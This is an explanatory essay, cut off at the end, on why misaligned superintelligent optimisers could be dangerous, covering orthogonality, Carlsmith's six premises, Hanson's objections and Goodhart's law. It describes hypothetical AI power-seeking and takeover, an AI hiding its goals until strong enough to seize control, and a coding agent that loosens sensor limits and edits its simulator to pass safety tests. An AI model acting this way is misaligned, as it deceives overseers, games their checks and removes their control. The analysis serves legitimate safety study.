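# What makes misaligned superintelligent optimisers dangerous: value difference, optimisation, power and capability

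## The basic argument and its terms

Misalignment risk is the possibility that people build an AI with goals they would not want it to have, and that the AI pursues those goals skilfully enough to do great and lasting harm. Most of the literature concerns the worst case, an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out the core of the argument in the 2000s and early 2010s, well before today's AI systems existed.

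The fear of AI must rest on more than a difference in goals, though in its shortest form the argument seems to go straight from that difference to disaster. People have different goals too. Neighbours vote for opposite parties, firms try to take each other's customers, and states with incompatible religions have shared borders for generations. Some of these differences end in terrible conflict, but when two people want different things, one does not ordinarily destroy the other. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) gives an example. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people have ideal experiences inside a simulation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, holds that such a future would have lost almost everything of worth. It is hard to think of a larger disagreement about value, yet it puts nobody in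 danger. The economist Robin Hanson uses a similar observation to argue against the whole concern, since future humans will also have values unlike ours. Carlsmith notes that history has not yet had an agent that becomes dictator of the accessible universe and rearranges all its matter to suit one consistent set of preferences.

Four main works developed the concern. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in early 2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) separated an agent's intelligence from its goals, and argued that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate ones. His book *Superintelligence* (2014)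 combined those two claims with an account of how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the starkest conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humanity will by default lose control of any superhuman AI, because companies train AI systems without understanding the result and the goals that emerge will be strange (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025).

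### Agents, goals and misalignment

An agent is a system that pursues objectives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a workable test: whether the system makes and executes plans based on a model of the world. A thermostat fails, and so does a forest fire, even though a fire brings about much the same result wherever it starts. The program MuZero passes because it learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request passes only if it chooses its output because the output serves some objective of its own.

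An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest by some goal. The standard example in this field is a system that makes paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reduces this system's search to two questions of fact, namely how many paperclips would result from a given policy and which policy would result in a large number of them. Neither question concerns what is right or reasonable.

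A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most other things they want.

The standard mathematical picture of an agent choosing among uncertain outcomes is expected utility. The agent puts a value on each outcome, weights it by its probability, and adds up the results:

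EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

*a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the value the agent puts on that outcome. Suppose U simply counts paperclips. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, and another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. The first plan scores 1,000 and the second 100,000, so the agent chooses the second. Nothing about an outcome affects the choice except through U, so two outcomes with the same number of paperclips score the same, whatever has happened to the people in them. How well this picture fits real AI systems is disputed, and Carlsmith's version of the argument tries not to rely on it.

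A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not a superintelligence because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they are not superintelligences either, because they are not unified enough to count as a single intellect.

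An AI is misaligned when it has goals that the people it affects, or its developers, would not want it to have. Carlsmith instead applies the word to behaviour, calling it misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. In both senses, misalignment differs from incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it predicted a share price wrongly still had the right goal. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

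Misalignment comes in degrees, and slight misalignment is nothing to worry about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned because it has a goal nobody would have chosen for it. Value difference is an even weaker notion than misalignment. It is a gap between what an AI's goals favour and what people's goals favour, and it implies nothing about how powerful the AI is or how it will behave.

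### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 paper argues for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals are the perpendicular axes of a graph, almost every point represents a possible agent.

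The argument depends heavily on what Bostrom means by "intelligence", which is skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner. The same reply applies to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and any fully rational being who grasped them would act on them, an agent might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them and still plan better than everyone else.

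The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but it could hold even if Hume is wrong. It would be enough, for instance, if some standing desire could be strong enough to override whatever pull a moral belief has. Bostrom also concedes exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long.

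Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is only that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The argument for the strong form is a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem and could use the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is, in principle, almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means. The claim does not cover goals that nobody could achieve for any money, such as making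 the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The thesis is about what is possible. Arbital draws two practical lessons from it: people could build a benevolent AI, but they could also fail, and the AI would not then decide to be benevolent of its own accord. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis also does not settle how likely a bad goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers for moving from this modest claim to the much bolder one that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. The modest claim does not support that conclusion, because it establishes only that a value difference could persist at any level of intelligence.

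### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses the paperclip maximiser twice, for different purposes. Bostrom first uses it to warn against assuming that machines will have human motives. A superintelligence might have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible, and might resist any attempt to change that goal. Readers often forget that, in the same passage, Bostrom finds it just as plausible that a superintelligence would lack the human wish to rebel and want only to serve humanity.

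Later in the paper, the paperclip example illustrates a mistake in which a well-meaning team gets the goal system wrong, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paper also describes other failures, such as builders making a superintelligence serve only themselves, or a machine creating what looks like a utopia but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

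The paperclip example is persuasive partly because it combines a strange goal with several other features. A person who cared only about paperclips would merely be eccentric. Bostrom's machine wants as many as possible, so no number is ever enough, and it has no other concern that might restrain it. It is also very powerful. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. The example cannot show how much of the danger comes from the goal and how much from the machine's other features.

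### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI is by 2070, and breaks the argument into six premises. The premise labels below are Thorstad's.

| Premise | Claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them | Capability and agency |
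| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Usefulness and cost |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Value difference, together with the usefulness of power |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in all) | Value difference, the usefulness of power, and opportunity |
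| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Superior capability and weak restraints |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Value difference, and a judgement about what makes a future good |

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of these estimates. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the first premise at about 65% and all six together at roughly 5%, which implies a probability of about 8% that the other five are all true if the first is. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

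A perfectly aligned system would satisfy both Possibility and Incentives, because neither depends on value difference. Nor do they require superintelligence, only a system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Carlsmith expects people to build planning systems mainly because so much valuable work, from running experiments to selling products, consists of choosing actions for their results. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if other kinds of system turned out to do that work equally well.

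The premises Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking concern the AI's goals, but they are more specific than their short labels suggest. They are about systems that seek *power* because of a flaw in their objectives, and a system can have flawed objectives without seeking power. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. People may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain control of anything or to stop engineers from correcting it. Similarly, contamination from a nuclear accident spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up.

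The step from a flawed goal to power-seeking depends on a further hypothesis, instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists several of these, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim and grants that someone might build a grid AI that plans cleverly for the wrong town and never considers seizing power. Thorstad holds that the whole argument depends mainly on this hypothesis, and that it requires a strong version, on which many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

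The AI's values again matter less for the Disempowerment premise. An AI with terrible goals but modest abilities would fail at this step, because people would notice and stop it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different set of claims, likewise separates disempowerment from power-seeking. It also lists as separate preconditions that some AIs pursue goals consistently over long periods, and that some know they are AIs and whether they are still in training.

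The last premise also concerns values. The loss of human control would be a smaller loss if the AIs that took over created a future that people would, on reflection, judge to be good. Carlsmith objects to disempowerment that systems outside human control impose on people, but does not assume that humans should always keep power. Thorstad points out that some philosophers would reject the premise altogether, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

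Even Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to the claim that different values are dangerous. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, they argue that creatures who share only some of our desires would probably still produce a catastrophe once they could get exactly what they wanted and cut humans out of the decision. Several things might make a difference in goals this dangerous. An AI may optimise so hard that a small error in its goal produces a large loss. Agents with unrelated goals may come into conflict because they need the same resources, such as energy and computing power. Law, trade and mutual concern, which restrain people with opposed values, may restrain an AI only weakly. An AI may also be so much more capable than people that they can't stop or correct it.

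## Why different values need not be dangerous

### Hanson's charge of partiality

Human values have changed greatly over the centuries. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Robin Hanson expects them to keep changing, and at a faster rate, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Genetic engineering and mind-reading technology would give people new ways to change. Each generation also takes over the wealth and positions of power of the one before it, and a future generation might do so violently, after hiding its intentions until it was strong enough. We therefore need a reason to worry more about AIs doing these things than about our own descendants doing them.

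Hanson thinks many people worry about AI because they are partial to humans, much as others are partial to their nation or race. He reached this view after more than a dozen conversations about AI risk with people of widely varying opinions. The more worried people tended to believe that human change is slow and stays within the bounds of some human essence, that AIs will be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, and that goodwill keeps the peace among humans. Hanson himself credits law and competition with most of that peace. He finds it hard to explain why these views go together unless the people who hold them are partial to humans.

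The correlation isn't very puzzling, because each of these views is a reason to think AIs more dangerous than future humans. People who hold several of them will naturally worry most, whatever they feel about machines. Even if partiality explains the fear, the fear could still be justified.

Carlsmith, in the essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), sets out the objection in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons. They think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
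2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The dispute is over step 2. Hanson defends it partly by arguing that AIs will resemble us. He expects companies to build early AIs to fill jobs that humans now do, so the AIs will share many of our habits and values, and the law will restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks this argument is too hasty. An AI could fit smoothly into the economy without having values like ours, just as a good salesman need not care about the product. And laws against murder and theft may stop protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power.

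Hanson's other defence of step 2 is that future humans will be stranger than we expect. Carlsmith takes this more seriously, but argues that it gives us no reason to relax about AI. If human values really will drift until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless even after careful reflection, he thinks anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more influence over those descendants.

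Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop later people from becoming different from them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of the process that gave it its values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments, would have agreed that slavery is wrong. But Hanson can't easily rely on that answer, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change.

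I think Carlsmith makes the stronger case in this exchange, but Hanson's comparison highlights an important distinction between a future full of values we dislike and a future in which someone kills us. The first does not imply the second, since our great-grandchildren may have values that horrify us without harming anyone now alive.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He replies that their argument from unpredictable goals to human extinction would also apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", we can't predict what "they" will want, so by this reasoning we should expect them to kill us. Some people answered that AIs will change faster than humans or have more pliable desires. Hanson thinks culture already changes people quickly and makes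 them quite pliable. He also doubts either that training is no guide at all to later behaviour or that people will lose all influence over AIs after the earliest stage.

How societies treat the old is a useful test of Hanson's point. By the time people are eighty, younger people with different values run the army, the courts and the hospitals, but they mostly still pay the old their pensions. Hanson would attribute this to the law, others to affection. Either way, something other than shared values protects the old, though this doesn't show that it would also protect people from AIs.

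### If humans had the power

The argument from value difference also applies to humans. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems that know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. AI might give particular people that much power, so AI Impacts lists this as a way AI could cause catastrophe even while doing what someone wants.

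Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, people with different moral systems agree that they should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but disagree about situations that nobody has had to face. Carlsmith adds the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. They have similar brains and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power one group might fill the universe with bliss, while the other might empty it of life to prevent suffering.

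All humans might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Selfishness makes it harder to believe, because if Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, reflection may not lead them to agree, however long it lasts.

Carlsmith suggests that people with different values can live together partly because they never have to find out what the others would do with unlimited power. Checks and balances, many other incentives and some shared norms prevent anyone from gaining that much power. He concludes that alignment begins to look less like a problem about values and more like one about the balance of power. His point doesn't depend on how far apart two sets of values must be before extreme optimisation makes the difference disastrous, which is a separate dispute about value fragility.

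A balance of power offers only limited reassurance, because AI might upset it. Having many AIs keep each other in check would not be enough to protect people either. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they might bargain with each other while people, who have little power and nothing to offer, get no share.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that adding powerful beings with different values doesn't always make us worse off. Population growth adds people whose values differ from ours, and each newcomer reduces our share of power, but few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader allowed that AIs might be different if they were warlike, stood outside our culture or naturally formed a coalition against humans. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson, doubts that they would form such a coalition.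 He argues that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a group opposed to everyone else.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that "human values" are a region rather than a point, since people differ from one another and a single person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the long-run future. Incentives can keep an agent in line across a larger surrounding region of values, as they do for most people with bad values, but Grace expects this larger region to shrink as the agent becomes more capable. Whether an imperfectly aligned AI is dangerous therefore depends on how close we can get to human values and how close we need to get, and Grace thinks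 nobody knows how close we need to get.

### Corporations and governments

Grace also tests the standard argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations cause real problems but, as far as most people can see, do not threaten to end civilisation. Yet the argument seems to apply to them. They have incentives to pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would want. A corporation that pursued only revenue might be useful for a while and then do great harm. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, so by this reasoning they should gradually accumulate power until they control the future.

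Grace doesn't conclude that AI is safe. She suggests several reasons why corporations have not destroyed the world: they consist of people, who can rein them in, and they may not be clever or coherent enough. If those are the reasons, the argument that AI is dangerous needs a further premise: that AI will lack human members who object, will be much more capable, or will pursue its goals more consistently.

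Staff who dislike what their firm is doing can leave, leak documents or work slowly, and a firm can't become much cleverer than the people it hires. An AI that did its own thinking would have no staff who might resist on grounds of conscience, and its developers might make it far more capable. This seems to me a good answer to the objection, but it relies on differences in capability and restraint, not on the AI's goals being any stranger than a corporation's.

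*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether Grace chose the right comparison. The US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. Corporations might have done the same if governments had let them, but no government would allow a company to keep nuclear weapons. On this view, corporations have a good record partly because governments are powerful enough to restrain them.

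Even so, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The post's author is unsure whether the history of governments supports or undermines the argument for AI risk. I think this history supports a narrower claim, that an organisation with bad goals becomes more dangerous as fewer others can stop it.

### How misaligned is dangerously misaligned?

Thorstad gives an AI that slightly overvalues green tea as an example of harmless misalignment, and he describes two harmful cases. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent assigns much less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it could outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

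Suppose a well-designed AI should count human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000 units. An AI that counts it as a loss of only 10 units underweights it. Another AI might count the full loss but also gain one unit from every paperclip. If disempowering people would let it make a billion extra paperclips, the gain would outweigh the loss. Now suppose the green tea AI counts the full loss and could never gain more than 500 units from extra tea. It is misaligned, but it does not underweight disempowerment, and its gain from tea could not outweigh the loss. Underweighting need not lead to disaster either. An AI that counted disempowering people as a loss of only 1,000 units, and could gain at most 500 from it, would still not disempower them.

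There are reasons to expect either kind of misalignment. Developers often reward an AI for something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad repeats Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from good rewards. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may also not notice a bad goal, especially if the AI has reason to hide it.

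Thorstad accepts that all this happens to some degree, but thinks the examples fall far short of what the argument requires. Many involve very simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs learn from a wider range of situations. Language models also show a good understanding of morality, which makes them less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

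This is weak evidence. Thorstad reports trying only GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model available, and he tested what it said it would do in an imaginary case, not what it did when it had something to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more basic reply on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could get top marks in a written ethics exam without being motivated by what it knows. An AI that wanted only tiny titanium cubes could work out which action was morally best, perhaps more accurately than we could, and still choose the one that produced the most cubes.

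The reply shows that an AI can understand a value without acting on it, but not that this usually happens in AIs trained to behave well. Thorstad could still say that a model with a rich understanding of what people mean is easier to train to act on that understanding than a simple agent in a world of keys and chests. This claim is about how training works, and neither a conversation with GPT-4o nor a thought experiment about a cube-maker can settle it.

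### What orthogonality leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. We can't infer from it whether we can give an AI the goals we intend, just as we can't infer whether someone can aim a gun from the fact that it can point in almost any direction. To find out, we would have to examine the AI and the people developing it.

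The mistake may be common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll of members of the effective altruism movement, in which 14 of 16 chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. The sample was tiny, and some respondents may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

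The same post quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit the target when acceptable goals are such a tiny part of an enormous space. That would be a good question if developers picked goals at random, but they choose their training data and discard models that behave badly. Hardly any of them want to wipe out humanity, and a strong wish to avoid that might make up for a good deal of technical difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic for a different reason. They think today's training methods tend to produce complex, weird and unintended goals. If they are right, the danger of bad goals comes from training rather than from the size of the space.

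### Three agents who want titanium cubes

Suppose the pessimists are right about AIs having strange goals, and three AIs each want tiny titanium cubes for their own sake, which no human does.

The first AI is weak. It runs on one old computer with no network connection, and it can act on its wish only by mentioning cubes whenever anyone asks it a question. Its values are as different from ours as any paperclip maximiser's, but its owner can switch it off.

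The second is very capable but easily satisfied. It wants one jar of cubes, and once it has them it has no further use for titanium or anything else. Grace notes that an easily satiated goal need not make an agent want to control everything. But if the AI wanted to be as certain as possible that the jar would always exist, it could go on building better defences around the jar for ever, so it is harmless only if it is also content with reasonable certainty.

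The third AI is capable and wants as many cubes as it can get, but it won't harm people to get them. It buys titanium and stops when nobody will sell. Thorstad similarly says that more money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with such scruples is no longer alien, since it shares an important value with us, but it still wants a universe full of cubes, and people could live beside it without sharing that wish.

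So a strange goal will lead an AI to seriously harm people only if at least three other things are also true.

Different values are dangerous only if the AI and people have rival claims, meaning that one side can't get all it wants without leaving the other with less. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are rivals. People with the same values can also be rivals. Two thirsty people may fight over one bottle of water because they both want it.

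The AI must also be willing to harm others to get what it wants. It could be willing without hating anyone if it gave no weight to human interests, just as a builder who drains a marsh usually has nothing against the frogs. Even a willing AI might buy what it wants rather than take it, if buying served its goals better.

Finally, to be dangerous, the AI must be able to overcome opposition. This depends as much on the people and institutions around it as on its own abilities. A company with a harmful goal faces courts, police and competitors, but nobody can tell from an AI's goal alone whether it would face similar opposition.

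## How optimisation pressure turns small errors into large losses

Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score well by its goal. A program that compares ten million plans applies more pressure than one that compares ten, and a program that can invent new kinds of plan applies more than one that chooses from a list. Two AIs that both value titanium cubes can differ in this pressure. If one jar of cubes is enough to meet an AI's goal, it has little effect on anyone, but an AI whose goal is to make as many cubes as possible has a use for every atom it can reach.

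Optimisation pressure matters because an AI's goal is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its developers want. For example, nobody can write down everything that makes an answer helpful, so developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once a person or machine optimises it.

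### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional. If a proxy equals the true goal plus random noise, picking the highest-scoring option partly selects for lucky noise. That option will usually be worse than its score suggests, though it is still the best bet. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a city is probably not its best player.

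Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks in the register without teaching them anything more. Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Scott Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives an AI example in which developers judge a system by its behaviour in training, and the system behaves well only until it has enough power to take over.

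Extremal failure matters most to the argument about superintelligence. A proxy may track a goal in every case anyone has seen, yet stop tracking it when the proxy takes an extreme value. Garrabrant's example is again height, as a proxy for basketball ability. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play basketball.

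Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the correlation fails. First, people learned a simplified relationship from a limited range of cases. A straight line can fit a gentle curve very well over a short stretch and be badly wrong further along. Second, the relationship itself changes. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect rule for low altitudes fails higher up.

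Searching harder makes this failure more likely. Garrabrant imagines a scatter of points whose horizontal and vertical positions are correlated, all lying within a large circle around the centre. Someone wants a high point but can measure only how far right each point is, so they take a sample and keep the rightmost. This works with a small sample, and works better with a somewhat larger one. With an enormous sample, the rightmost point lies at the right edge of the circle, where its height is close to zero. Very few of the points that produced the correlation were near that edge.

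*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about the regressional form and calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, but neither objection affects the extremal form.

### Food and medicine

Suppose a town has 100 units of labour and cares about two goods. If x units go to food and y units go to medicine, the true value of the result is

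V = ln x + ln y

With logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and having almost none of either good is a disaster. At the start, each good gets 10 units and 80 units are idle. The town puts an AI in charge and gives it a proxy that counts only x.

| Food (x) | Medicine (y) | Idle labour | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 4.61 |
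| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 99.9 | 2.30 |

At first the AI puts idle labour to work and the town gains. Once no idle labour remains, the AI can produce more food only by taking labour from medicine. Moving labour from medicine to food changes the true value at a rate of 1/x − 1/y per unit, which is about −0.09 at (90, 10), −0.99 at (99, 1) and −9.99 at (99.9, 0.1). Each step adds less food and harms the town more, and the true value has no lower limit because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero.

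The error in the AI's goal, leaving out medicine, is the same in every row, so the harm comes from how far the search goes. Someone who saw only the move from (10, 10) to (90, 10) would have good evidence that the proxy worked. The best possible outcome, 50 units of each good, is worth 7.82, so that move achieved most of the available improvement.

The kind of error matters too. If the proxy had given medicine a tenth of its proper weight, an AI that optimised it perfectly would have stopped at about (90.9, 9.1), where the true value is 6.72. Even a badly underweighted good can be well protected when losing the last of it is very harmful. But with a hundredth of the proper weight, the town would end up roughly where it started.

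Other small errors do more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is accurate except that it also gives the agent a twentieth of the large reward for being at an intermediate step. An agent that stays at that step collects the small reward continually and averages more than it would by continuing to the goal, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the goal.

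### When over-optimisation is certain

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the food and medicine result. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and true utility U(s) rises with each attribute in the state s. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level bᵢ. The robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and it keeps raising the proxy score until it is as close as possible to the highest attainable score.

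The theorem has two conditions:

1. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, for any utility level u, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or below if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind described, whatever search method the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

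The town satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the second, because labour for medicine can fall almost to zero. If a law guaranteed medicine 5 units of labour, the AI would stop at (95, 5), where the true value is 6.16, and the town would still be better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers can include only two of these in the system's proxy objective. Whichever two they choose, overall utility eventually falls below its starting level. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no estimate of how much a real system could optimise before the losses began.

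In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not actions. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be harmless because nobody would accept its code changes.

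Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

The probability p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose p is one in a million, the threshold for catastrophe is a value of 0.5, and perfect pursuit of a random goal typically achieves a value of about 0.01. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, so a designer would have to answer at least 2.3 million yes-or-no questions, which is a lot of work but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of alternatives because most would turn out to be unattainable.

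The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Another theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Modern AI systems generalise much more freely, so it is unclear how closely the result applies to them.

### Why the shape of the error matters

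Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy is wrong by a random amount, the frequency of extreme errors can matter more than the typical size of the error. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error, and ask what happens to V when a system accepts only options whose score exceeds a threshold.

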